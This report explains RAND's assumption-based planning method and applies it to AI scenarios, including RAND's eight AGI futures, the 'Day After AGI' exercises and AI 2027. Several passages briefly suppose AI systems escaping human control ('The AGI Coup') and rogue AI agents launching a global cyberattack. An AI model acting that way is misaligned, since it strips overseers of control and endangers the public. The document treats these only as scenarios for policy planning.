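# Assumption-based planning for the technical premises of AI scenarios

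## What is assumption-based planning?

Assumption-based planning (ABP) is a method for finding what the makers of a plan have taken for granted, asking which of those things could turn out false, and preparing in case they do. Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research institute in California, developed it for the US Army. It has travelled since: Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a book of 2002 by the mathematician who led the work, reports uses in all the main American services, a large water district, universities and a Fortune 100 company. ABP yields no forecast, and it does not supply the plan either. Its users start from a plan that already exists and come away with a list of warning signs to watch and a list of things to do now. (The technique of the same name that Pellier and Fiorino (2004), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe, in which software agents build a joint plan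 by conjecture and refutation, is something else.)

Like an army planner, someone who writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop over the next ten years relies on assumptions and may have stated only some of them. These include how people will build the systems, how much computing power they will have and what it will all cost. ABP offers a way to find the unstated ones. Explicit uses of it on AI are few and partial, though, so the method is easier to learn from army planning, where it began.

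### Why the Army wanted it

In the 1980s the Army's Training and Doctrine Command ran a long-range exercise called Army 21. It looked up to 30 years ahead to determine how the Army's operational concept, its general account of how it means to fight, might have to change. The planners worked by extrapolation. According to *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a RAND report with the same title as the later book, they gathered data on trends, selected the important ones, projected them into a most likely future world with a few variants, and then planned for that world.

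RAND researchers Ben-Horin and Schwarz (1988) reviewed the Army's concept at the time in *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept*. They suggested that anyone looking 30 to 40 years ahead should compare a range of visions, since projections that far out are bound to be highly speculative. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed later wrote in another RAND report, *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, that extrapolating over 30 years had seemed of dubious merit even then.

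ABP began before the Cold War ended. In the preface to *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar puts the start in 1987, when he and Morlie Levin took on the Army's planning problem, two years before the Berlin Wall fell. The Soviet collapse later created the demand for ABP, because it ruled out the one future for which nearly everybody had planned and turned a worry about the distant future into a worry about the next few years.

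Dewar and colleagues explain the change by distinguishing uncertainty about means from uncertainty about ends. For most of the Cold War, the Army was confident that the Soviet Union would remain the main threat for another 10 or 20 years, and the open questions were about how best to meet it. Its goals usually became uncertain only in plans that looked 25 or more years ahead. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the goals were uncertain in short-range plans too. Dewar and colleagues argue that extrapolation is a good basis for planning as long as the most likely world has roughly an even chance of coming about. If the chance is lower, planners who prepare only for that world will probably face a different one.

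The usual remedy was to plan for a worst case that combined every known threat. But if one threat recedes, planners cannot tell which measures to drop, because no measure is tied to a specific threat. ABP ties each action to a single assumption, so when that assumption weakens or strengthens, planners know which action to reconsider.

### The terms and the five steps

In ABP, an assumption is an assertion about some characteristic of the future on which a plan rests, whether or not anyone has stated it. Dewar and colleagues deliberately left truth out of the definition, because judgements can pass for facts. Somebody inferred the figure in "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" from indirect measurements, though the sentence reads as fact, and people can hold a judgement for so long that they stop seeing it as one. Unstated assumptions are the most rewarding to find but the hardest to defend, because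 the analyst has no sentence to point to and has to argue from the weight of evidence in documents and interviews.

An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan, and most assumptions are not. In 1993 load-bearing assumptions were called "important", which was awkward because an assumption can concern something important without being load-bearing. For example, the Army expected to fight alongside other nations' forces and had spent a lot of money and energy preparing for it. If it had to fight alone on some occasion, it would still operate the same way, so the assumption was not "important" in this sense.

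An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could break it within the planning horizon, the furthest date the planning considers. Without a horizon, every assumption would be vulnerable, since anything can change eventually. To find the vulnerable assumptions, planners collect elements of change, which are plausible events or conditions within the horizon that differ from today and bear on the plan. Planners have to judge both what is plausible and what bears on the plan, and people get both wrong. Technologists tend to underestimate how quickly change can come. Swiss watchmakers misjudged what was relevant when they produced the first digital watch and decided that it had little to do with their profession.

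At this stage, planners try to cover what could happen, and they lose most of the benefit if they predict what will happen instead. The Army's old operational concept relied on the assumption that large American forces would be stationed in Europe. That assumption could have failed if an invader had overrun the continent, the Europeans had asked the Americans to leave, or public opinion at home had forced a withdrawal. It could also have failed because the threat disappeared, which is what happened. Dewar and colleagues concede that planners would not have picked this as the most plausible failure.

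For assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, ABP produces signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates that an assumption's vulnerability is changing. A shaping action is something the organisation does now to make an assumption hold, or to make it fail where failure is preferable. A hedging action is something it does now to be better prepared if the assumption fails. Dewar illustrates the difference between shaping and hedging with the example of having a dinner date and an unreliable car. Taking the car in for repair is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour whether you could borrow his is a hedging action.

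The wording of the steps changed slightly between the 1993 report and the 2002 book. In the report, the planner identifies the important assumptions in step 1. In the book, the planner only looks for assumptions in step 1, then tests in step 2 which ones are load-bearing and which are vulnerable.

| Step | Wording of 1993 | Wording of 2002 | What the planner needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify important assumptions | Identify assumptions | A plan |
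| 2 | Identify assumption vulnerabilities | Identify load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions | Step 1, a planning horizon, elements of change |
| 3 | Define signposts | Identify signposts | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Define shaping actions | Develop shaping actions | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 5 | Define hedging actions | Develop hedging actions | Steps 1 and 2, then replanning as though the assumption had failed |

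Only the first two steps must be done in order. Once planners know which assumptions could fail and how, they can take the other three in any order or all at once. The timing of those three can still be linked, since a hedge that would badly disrupt current work may have to wait until a signpost appears. There is a rule for deciding which actions can wait.

Planners can also stop early. The steps move from thinking about the future to acting on it, and Dewar and colleagues suggest that a strong leader may need only the first two or three to inform a decision. The Army did this in 1995, when it asked RAND to test Force XXI, its concept for operations in the early twenty-first century. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed carried out only steps 1 and 2. They drew some 51 explicit assumptions and 21 implicit ones from the documents, asked Army planners to comment on their importance and vulnerability, and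 left the remaining steps to the Army's staff.

### One assumption through all five steps

RAND first tried the method in its Army 21 study, and Dewar and Levin (1992) gave the first account of it in *Assumption-based planning for Army 21*. They needed a plan to start from, but the doctrine at the time was about to change, so they used its likely successor, AirLand Battle-Future, a draft concept that looked 15 years ahead. They worked from the documents as they stood in September 1990. After reading all the documents, they met with the officers who had written them, and together they agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit.

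One of the implicit assumptions was "Our long-range weapons will be militarily effective." To show that the concept depended on this, the analysts had to go through the documents and note where the concept relied on the weapons, how it would suffer if they did not work, and that nobody had discussed what to do in that case. The assumption easily passed the load-bearing test, because the concept was in serious trouble without effective long-range weapons. Dewar and colleagues remark that, of the sample assumptions they print, arguably only the implicit ones were important in their sense.

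For step 2 they needed elements of change 25 to 30 years out, which they got from a Delphi survey, a RAND technique that collects expert opinion in several rounds so that no dominant member can sway the group. Participants had to imagine that they had slept for 30 years and knew nothing about the world they woke to except that no major nuclear war had taken place. They then had to guess the Army's roles, missions and operational concept. Before guessing, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions, none of which could depend on an earlier one.

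In the first round, the participants wrote their questions alone. In the second, they saw everybody's questions and drew up a new list of ten. In the third, they ranked their own questions and explained how each related to the way the Army would fight. The fiction of the long sleep kept them from extrapolating from current events. The questions also served as elements of change, because each pointed to something an expert thought might be different. Sixteen people began and fourteen finished. All of them were at RAND, although almost half were serving officers on a fellowship there, and a survey that small can fail to reveal assumptions its members share.

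Dewar and colleagues next matched the questions with the assumptions they would break. They acknowledge that they had no systematic procedure for this, and they arrived at four pairs through discussion. The first paired the Army's primary role in keeping global stability with the question of whether the United States was still the world's policeman. The second paired American parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility with a question about the rise of a threatening military power. The question in the third pair was whether the Army had taken on more domestic missions than the concept covered. The fourth paired the assumption about long-range weapons with the question of whether there had been substantial breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion and transport technology, along with a supporting question about whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield.

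The Training and Doctrine Command then held a three-day workshop on four future worlds, one for each broken assumption. In the world where the long-range weapons no longer worked, other countries had acquired the means to counter precision guidance and stealth, the technologies behind the American lead. Signposts for this were comparatively easy to name: the demonstration of a countermeasure, its fielding, and its visible spread to other armies. The time from demonstration to fielding is fairly predictable, so the Army could use the first signpost to estimate roughly when the others would follow. The participants added a more worrying signpost, a war in which the weapons plainly failed, much as anti-tank weapons had caused surprise in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. A warning that comes during a war is of little use, and Dewar and colleagues conclude that the Army should start some kind of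 hedge at once.

The political worlds were far harder to recognize. If the United Nations steps into a conflict instead of the United States, that one case doesn't show that it has taken over as the world's policeman, and they think even seven in a row wouldn't. Workshop participants tried hard but found no single event that would clearly show that this world had arrived.

Planners begin step 4 by asking whether the organisation would dislike the change, a question that is easy to skip. For the weapons, the answer was clearly yes, and the main shaping action was to spend enough on research into countermeasures, and into counters to those countermeasures, to keep the weapons effective. Dewar and colleagues admit that this may look obvious, but ABP also made it clear that the Army's doctrine would weaken along with its technical edge. The participants decided that they preferred the world where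 the Army had lost its primary role abroad to their own, so they looked for shaping actions that would bring it about.

Step 5 is the most laborious, because the planners have to treat a possible failure as certain and plan again from there. How they describe the failed-weapons world depends on who is asking. Engineers who must restore the weapons need the details of the enemy's countermeasures, while officers who must rewrite doctrine can do without those details and need to think about how to fight when they can no longer create the conditions for a decisive engagement. Dewar and colleagues name no specific hedge for this assumption. They say more about the replanning for the world with a diminished role abroad, where the participants redesigned the Army around a small combat force of three to five divisions, a large reserve for domestic assistance and training, and an active-duty corps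 to train the National Guard and Reserves. The planners keep as hedges only the actions from such a redesign that someone must take today to leave the option open.

Planners could write a world for every combination of failed assumptions. With M vulnerabilities there are 2<sup>M</sup> − 1 combinations, which makes 15 for the four in the Army study and 1,023 for ten. Dewar and colleagues reduce this to M worlds by taking the failures one at a time, except where someone can clearly show that a particular combination has effects of its own. This limits the work, but its drawbacks are greatest where one failure makes another more likely.

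Dewar describes a case involving a close relative of the weapons assumption, that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. In 1987, RAND identified this assumption as load-bearing and vulnerable, and the Army changed its doctrine to explicitly address the importance of keeping the lead. This account, from one of the method's inventors, is evidence that ABP can change what planners write down. Because the lead held, it doesn't show whether the Army would have coped better with losing it.

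### From a plan to an AI scenario

An AI scenario describes how AI and the world around it might develop over time. Some scenarios are dated storylines backed by forecasts. Others outline several alternative futures, as RAND's 2025 scenarios about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) do. A scenario may describe what its writer expects, or only something the writer thinks readers should be ready for.

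The word "scenario" can cause confusion here because ABP already uses scenarios. Army planners wrote one for each broken assumption near the end of the process, to replan within it. When ABP is applied to an AI scenario, the scenario replaces the plan as the starting point, a role it fits less well. Dewar and colleagues once tried the method on an early draft of an Army modernisation plan, a ranked list of everything desirable with no limit on cost, and got only assumptions too general to be of use. They judged the plan ready for ABP after planners had made choices to fit a budget. By the same reasoning, ABP should produce more useful results for an AI scenario with dates, quantities and budgets than for one that specifies only fast progress.

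The rest of this report deals mainly with three kinds of assumption, which together make up a scenario's technical premises. Explaining them requires a few terms from the field.

A paradigm is a general way of building AI. In the present one, developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text, using enormous amounts of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and their software rewards the successful attempts. A scenario's paradigm premise is the assumption that an approach like this will keep producing the progress the scenario describes.

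In AI, compute means computing power. Training compute is the amount developers put into making a model, most of it before anyone can use the model. Larger training runs have been a main source of better models, so many forecasts start from them.

Inference compute is the computing power needed to run a model after it has been trained. It rises with the number of people or programs using the model and with the time the model spends on each problem, since many current systems do better when they work through more intermediate steps before answering. A company can therefore have enough chips to train a powerful model but too few to run it widely.

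The compute premise is that the computing power for training and running AI will grow at some stated or implied rate. The cost premise concerns how expensive it is to build or match a leading system, and so how many companies and states can do it. Like the Army's confidence in its long-range weapons, these premises are often unwritten. A storyline in which a laboratory sets a million copies of an AI researcher to work requires a very large supply of inference compute, even if chips never come up.

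## Which AI scenarios have used the method, and how far did they take it?

RAND researchers have published one study of AI futures that credits ABP by name, and they used little of the method beyond its first step. Searches for the method's name up to October 2026 found no other AI scenario study that mentions it, but they would miss unpublished government work and anyone who used the steps under a different name. One likely reason is that ABP is meant for people who have a plan to protect, and many AI scenarios don't include a plan.

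### A scenario is not a plan

According to Dewar and colleagues, ABP works best on a plan that is close to implementation, meaning that somebody has faced the limits on resources and made the difficult choices. The plan doesn't have to be detailed. ABP is most useful to people at the top of an organisation who look far ahead, and their plans are always sketchy. The writer of an AI scenario may not have had to make any difficult choices.

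The order of work also differs, since ABP planners write their fictional worlds late, from the plan's broken assumptions. Dewar and colleagues surveyed the business literature on planning and found no clear instructions for generating scenarios and nothing like their own practice of starting from vulnerable assumptions.

AI scenario writers usually choose the driving factors first, build worlds from them, and extract the assumptions afterwards, if at all. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six critical uncertainties in different ways to produce five narratives. CFG, a European think tank, started its scenarios from a list of 25 parameters that could shape how AI develops. Scenarios built this way can be coherent and useful, but they aren't tied to a particular plan, so nobody knows in advance whose plans they should call into question.

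This makes "load-bearing" ambiguous, because either a scenario's storyline or a decision that somebody makes after reading it can depend on an assumption. In an example that Dewar and colleagues retell, the oil company Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field. In one of Shell's scenarios, the Soviet Union competed for the European gas market and tried to remove a ceiling that limited European purchases of Soviet gas to 35 percent. That storyline depended on what Soviet leaders wanted, while Shell's decision depended on a gas price high enough to pay for the platform. One of Shell's hedges was an extra effort to cut the platform's cost, which would help no matter why the price fell.

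The same can happen with a technical premise. Suppose that in some scenario only the United States and China can afford to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The storyline depends on this premise, because there would be many more players if AGI were cheap. An official's decision to restrict exports of advanced chips also depends on it, since the restrictions achieve little if a rival can manage with few chips. But an official deciding whether to protect the power grid against AI-assisted cyberattacks can largely ignore the premise, because the grid needs protection in either case. An analyst therefore can't tell which of a scenario's assumptions matter to a reader without knowing what that reader has to decide.

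Dewar and colleagues saw how much the missing choices matter when they worked on the Army Modernization Memorandum, the Training and Doctrine Command's strategy for renewing the Army's equipment. They had extracted nothing useful from this ranked wish list, and they decided this was because its drafters had done their job well. The list covered almost anything that could happen, so hardly any event could have proved it wrong. The ranking was open to dispute, but it wouldn't matter if money were unlimited. Once officials had fitted the list to a budget and the oversight agencies had adjusted it, it reflected a much narrower view of what would be important, and the assumptions lay in what the Army had chosen and given up. Dewar and colleagues warn that people still rarely apply one coherent set of criteria to such trade-offs, so the finished plan may rest on conflicting assumptions.

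AI scenarios written for no particular decision-maker share this defect only in part. A storyline commits its writer to one course of events, so a reader can ask what would have stopped it, which wasn't possible with the wish list. But the writer doesn't have to weigh the trade-offs behind those events, and can add another data centre without considering what a government would have to give up to build it. A set of scenarios written to span all the main outcomes is closer to the wish list, because together they allow for almost anything. One remedy is to involve people who have decisions to make. For its *AI National Security Scenarios*, the Canadian think tank CIGI held a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

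### RAND's eight futures

The study that credits ABP is *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025). They write that they "drew inspiration" from ABP and used it to "tease out important signposts" that could lead to their fictitious worlds. They cite the 1993 report and describe its logic correctly. They also borrowed from another RAND tradition, decision-making under deep uncertainty, which led them to focus on outcomes that would matter greatly even if they were unlikely.

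They first reviewed the literature and statements by industry, journalists and technologists. Then they drafted some scenarios and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. The interviewers presented a handful of outcomes, from a "New Renaissance" in which humanity keeps AGI in check to a "neomedieval" world in which non-state groups use AGI. They asked interviewees which outcome was most likely, which was preferable, and why. They also asked what would follow if private companies led development or if the American government took it over.

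These questions invite opinions on scenarios rather than look for assumptions. The interview guide contains no question about what a scenario assumes or what could break it. Interviewees might reveal some assumptions when they explain why they consider an outcome likely, but only those they already had in mind. The Army study, by contrast, used its survey of experts to collect things that might change.

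The interviewees regularly returned to how centralised AGI development would be, and this became the first of two axes. Either several actors race to develop AGI or one actor leads. On the second axis, AGI empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because someone halts its development. Together, the axes give eight scenarios. Dewar and colleagues thought that more than six worlds tend to become unwieldy, but they allowed a dozen or more for exploratory work like this.

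Each scenario consists of a short vignette followed by a section on its key assumptions. Many of these are political, such as continued cooperation between the United States and its allies. The table lists the premises about cost and compute. The third column gives those stated in the study, and the last column adds some inferred from the storylines, which seem to depend on them although Pavel and colleagues don't say so.

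| Scenario | Who develops AGI, and what follows | Stated premise about cost or compute | Premise the storyline also seems to need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors; the United States gains | Limits on chips and other inputs hold rivals back | Rivals can't make up for scarce chips with better methods |
| Cold War 2 | Several actors; China reaches parity with the United States | AGI stays as resource-intensive as in 2025 | Both countries can keep paying for it |
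| The Wild Frontier | Many actors; states lose power | AGI is cheap and easy to develop, and advanced chips are widely available | AGI is also cheap to run |
| The Corked Bottle | Several actors; a treaty slows them down | AGI stays resource-intensive or hard to develop | It needs data centres that inspectors can find |
| The New '90s | The United States leads and gains | Chip production and large data centres grow greatly in the United States | There is enough electricity for them |
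| Authoritarian Advantage | China leads and gains | None | China has compute to spare for partner countries |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies lead; AGIs escape human control | Only well-resourced companies can build AGI | There is enough inference compute to run AGIs throughout the economy and the military |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The United States leads; China takes drastic action | Control of key points in the AI supply chain can stop a rival | The rival has no way round them |

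The cost premise matters more than the two axes suggest. Cold War 2, The Wild Frontier and The Corked Bottle are all in the row for several actors, but Cold War 2 and The Corked Bottle depend on AGI staying expensive, while The Wild Frontier depends on it being cheap. "Several" can therefore mean two superpowers or any number of companies and militant groups, depending on the cost. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their axes are not fully independent. They write that if training becomes cheaper and easier, independent developers multiply and it gets harder for a single country to dominate.

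If the cost premise failed in Cold War 2, the result would look much like The Wild Frontier. That is close to how ABP makes a world. Pavel and colleagues do something similar, more deliberately, with the assumption that developers can keep AGI under control. They adopt it in the first scenario, point out how much depends on it, and reverse it in The AGI Coup. They say of the last scenario that controlling the supply chain might not stop a determined rival, and that AGI would then probably spread to many actors.

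They keep the assumption that AGI is possible and will be transformative in all eight scenarios. Development is halted in two of them, in one by a treaty after an accident and in the other by a conflict between great powers. There is no scenario in which large language models stop improving well short of AGI, or in which AGI arrives and changes little. This is a reasonable choice for a study of how AGI would affect world politics. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, also sets aside whether and when AGI will emerge. But officials who plan from the eight scenarios would have to test the biggest technical premise by other means. The interviewers did ask each expert whether humanity was on a path to AGI, but the published summary of themes contains no tally of the answers.

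The scenarios contain equally little about paradigm, and none specifies how developers build AGI. The closest to a paradigm premise is a remark in The New '90s that foreign developers might fall behind because they fail to find technical approaches that need less compute. This is one of several possible reasons for their lag, so the storyline does not depend on it. Unlike AI 2027, a month-by-month storyline that Pavel and colleagues cite, the scenarios also give no future amounts of compute, prices or date for AGI.

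Some of the other key assumptions nearly restate the outcome. Authoritarian Advantage, for example, assumes that AGI provides fundamental advantages to authoritarian systems. A planner can do little with that except agree or disagree. The cost premises are more useful because people can investigate them separately from the outcome.

### How many of the steps are there?

Pavel and colleagues did step 1 for each scenario in the sense that they listed assumptions, most of which they had built in themselves. They did step 2 only partly, because they gave no planning horizon and didn't search systematically for events that might break an assumption. Their stated aim was to challenge readers to weigh how plausible the assumptions are, so they left much of step 2 to the reader.

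Pavel and colleagues go further in places. In the first scenario, private firms fund AGI because it is profitable, and they write that if this assumption failed, the government would have to invest more aggressively. This tests whether the assumption is load-bearing and begins to suggest a response. They also doubt the same scenario's assumption that a technical lead brings geopolitical advantage. A country close behind might get most of the benefits, unless it has too little compute to catch up, and they call the matter unclear.

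The study mentions signposts when it describes the method but does not return to them. It contains no signpost with a threshold, such as a training cost below which a small company could build AGI. The closest example is in the fictional scenario The Corked Bottle, where governments that suspect each other of cheating on the treaty watch for scientific breakthroughs and for sudden changes in economic growth and infrastructure. A real government could turn these into signposts, but it would have to decide how large a change counts.

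Pavel and colleagues also don't label anything a shaping or hedging action, and they state that they offer no specific policy recommendations based on the assumptions. In their conclusion, they do name export controls, research funding and international governance as levers that could make AGI development more or less centralised. In ABP these would be candidate shaping actions, but a planner must first decide whether more or less centralisation is desirable. That is hard here because each row of the grid contains one outcome that favours the United States and one that favours its adversaries. They also remark that robust safety and alignment work may be necessary on any geopolitical path, which is closer to a hedging action, though it isn't a preparation for the failure of any one assumption.

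Stopping early is legitimate by the standards of the 1993 report. Dewar and colleagues think step 1 alone can be worthwhile, because an organisation that knows its assumptions understands itself better. But that benefit goes to whoever holds the assumptions. Pavel and colleagues listed the assumptions of scenarios they had written themselves, so no ministry or company learned from the list what it had been taking for granted.

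### Crises as signposts

Another group of RAND projects has a simulated decision-maker. In the "Day After AGI" exercises, as RAND describes them, participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of cabinet-level officials. They work out what a crisis means for national security, discuss the options their staffs present, and recommend a course to the president. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that each crisis is also meant as "a signpost on a path to a transformative AI future".

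A session takes two hours. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations. Girven hopes the exercises will help government agencies "stress-test assumptions". The counts show that many people have taken part, but not that any agency has changed a plan.

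In Two Moonshots, which the team ran six times, the committee first hears from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for government support and claims to have passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI. Participants had to judge whether the technical claims were true. They debated what was holding the companies back, and often recommended capital investment, looser energy regulation and access to government data. How aggressive a response they favoured depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and on how much time they believed was left, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI.

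ABP uses "signpost" more strictly, for a clear sign about one assumption, and Dewar and colleagues say the main difficulty is making sure that the sign is unambiguous and not a deliberate deception. This was also the main difficulty for the participants in Two Moonshots. Its events would be poor signposts by ABP's standard because they could bear on several assumptions at once, such as that the United States will keep its lead or that officials will have years of warning. The company also makes its claim while asking for help, so it has an obvious interest in whether the claim is believed.

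A similar problem arose in an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report that in four runs participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI agent or someone else. Many thought that present capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if the attacker really was an AI agent that had spread that far. They therefore wanted the government to develop rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan before any such crisis.

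Those are hedging actions, although they aren't called that, and here the exercises get further than the eight futures. The participants imagined that the failure had already happened and worked back to what someone should do today, which is the logic of step 5. They had much less time for it than the Army's planners had in their three-day workshop. RAND has continued the series with *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which also ends with capabilities to develop in advance, including better monitoring of how AI capabilities proliferate and early warning of biological threats.

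### Similar ideas under other names

Some AI strategists recommend preparation that would help whichever assumption failed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritise avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. They want a more resilient AI ecosystem, ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and as many long-term options as possible for decision-makers. RAND's AGI centre similarly asks, in *Planning and Preparedness*, which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a new risk materialises.

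This resembles hedging, but the measures aren't tied to a single assumption, so planners don't have to guess which one will fail. But when one danger recedes, they can't tell which measures to drop, a problem Dewar and colleagues also saw in worst-case planning. A measure that is cheap and useful in any case doesn't need to be tied to an assumption, but national resilience is expensive, and planners will eventually have to justify each part of it.

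Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* comes closer to ABP's starting point. The research group recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, to help people who work on AI governance evaluate strategies when neither expertise nor forecasting gives reliable predictions. An analyst with a strategy to evaluate can ask which assumptions the decision depends on, as well as which ones the scenario's story depends on.

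A later RAND report proposes something like the signposts that the eight futures lack. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise decision-makers to set "reassessment triggers" based on observable indicators. Their two examples are an AI system that completes several-week software projects without help, and AI systems substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. If either happened, they write, the assumptions behind scenarios with longer timelines would need revision. Each trigger thus has a threshold and a link to particular assumptions, as a signpost in ABP should. But the second is hard for outsiders to observe, because AI companies are best placed to measure how much of their research is automated. Sarma and colleagues expect individual companies to be reluctant to share the figure, and they suggest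 that the industry agree on a common way of measuring it.

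## How are a scenario's technical premises found?

Step 1 of ABP takes judgement, but most of it is close reading that another person could repeat. AI 2027 is a good text to practise on because it gives dates and quantities for nearly everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models help with AI research and then take it over. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company can, but faster and more cheaply. In one of the two endings, its AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task by December.

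The writers also published five supplements on compute, timelines, takeoff (how fast AI improves once it does the research itself), AI goals, and security. Scott Alexander, a co-author, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the supplements turn a "cool story" into a contribution to a research-backed debate. The team did not use ABP themselves. The premises below come from applying step 1 to their work.

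### Stated and unstated assumptions

Dewar and colleagues divide explicit assumptions into directed and elected ones. A directed assumption comes from someone with authority over the planners, for example that NATO will still exist in 15 years. An elected assumption is one the planners choose themselves, for example that no major nuclear exchange will take place in the period.

Implicit assumptions are either unrecognised or suppressed. The planners who drafted the Army's future concept assumed, without recognising it, that the Army would at least match any enemy in long-range weapons. They also assumed that a separate Army would still exist in 15 years. Dewar and colleagues count this second assumption as suppressed, meaning that planners know about it but leave it unsaid. Dewar and colleagues take no position on whether it should stay unsaid, but they recommend reviewing it now and then,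 in private if necessary.

Dewar points out in *A taxonomy of assumptions* (2002), a chapter of his book, that planners need assumptions to reduce the uncertainties to a manageable few before they can make progress. Listing someone's assumptions is therefore not an accusation.

In AI work, directed assumptions would come from whoever commissions a scenario, such as a ministry that tells its contractor to assume AGI by 2030. The explicit assumptions in AI 2027 look elected. The plainest are in a chart caption in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which excludes large-scale catastrophes, slowdowns imposed by governments or the companies themselves, and significant supply chain disruptions. Outsiders can rarely tell an unrecognised assumption from a suppressed one, because only the writers know what they noticed.

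### Searching the text

The analyst first has to choose which version of the scenario to study. The Army analysts set a cut-off date because the concept kept changing. An analysis of AI 2027 needs one too, because its writers have added dated notes and corrections. The notes are useful evidence about a premise, but they shouldn't replace what the writers assumed in April 2025.

The simplest method is to search for particular words. Lessonist's *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar*, a summary of the 2002 book, recommends highlighting every "will" and every "must". "Will" tends to signal a belief about the world ("Technology will reshape the sector"), and "must" signals what planners think they have to do about it. Lessonist goes too far in calling every "will" a load-bearing assumption, since most assumptions aren't load-bearing.

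The search works poorly on the story, which is written in the present tense, as when OpenBrain "is building" the biggest data centres ever. It works better on the supplements if the analyst also searches for "expect", "project" and "assume". For example, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) has notes that begin with "Assumes", one of which puts the useful life of chips at roughly four years.

Such a search finds only premises the writers stated. To find unstated ones, the analyst takes an event and asks what must be true of the technology for it to happen. Dewar and colleagues advise starting with statements that reflect a choice. An analyst can infer something about the expected world from "We will stress offensive operations" but little from "We will produce the highest quality soldiers", because no army would aim for the opposite.

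OpenBrain makes such a choice in June 2027, when it decides against new giant training runs and instead gives its existing model near-continuous reinforcement learning. That makes sense only if reinforcement learning still has a lot to add to a model of that size. The same paradigm premise appears in Dean's compute table, where pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, falls from 60 percent of the leading company's training compute in 2024 to 5 percent in late 2027.

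Lessonist describes a related test, which is to look for a missing "therefore". Planners seldom spend a lot of money without a reason, so if no stated belief explains a large expense, an unstated one probably does. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate in a footnote that OpenBrain spends about $4 billion a year paying people to record themselves solving long tasks. The company already produces huge amounts of synthetic data, so the expense suggests that models can't yet generate everything they need to learn long tasks.

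### Working back from a date

When premises are stated as quantities, an analyst can also check whether they are enough to produce an event. The superhuman coder of March 2027 is a good test case. Lifland and Jurkovic start from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the horizon for 80 percent success was 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate of its doubling time was 4.5 months.

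Doubling every 4.5 months for 24 months multiplies the horizon by 2<sup>24/4.5</sup>, or about 40, which brings it to about ten hours in March 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic consider it about as likely that growth accelerates, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before, which gives about 38 hours. But Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs is a month and a half of work, and Lifland's, which he defines somewhat differently, is ten years.

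Their ranges are wide (Jurkovic's starts at 16 hours), so they don't rule out the date. But at the central estimates, the event requires something beyond the trend, such as AI that speeds up research well before it can take it over. In the story, AI assistance already makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster in early 2026, and the forecasting models contain similar early speed-ups. According to a December 2025 note to the timelines supplement, a bug had exaggerated these speed-ups in one model and shifted its median date by about nine months. Few readers of the story would have picked out this assumption, though it had a large effect on the forecast.

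The accelerating version also implies that the time horizon becomes infinite around December 2028. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months. Someone who accepts that each doubling gets a little quicker may not notice this implication.

### Asking the writers, and noticing what is missing

The Army analysts could settle their list in person with the concept's authors. An analyst who can't meet the writers of AI 2027 can use interviews with them instead. AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland, covers, among other topics, when time horizons go infinite and how many AI companies there will be. The number of companies bears directly on the cost premise.

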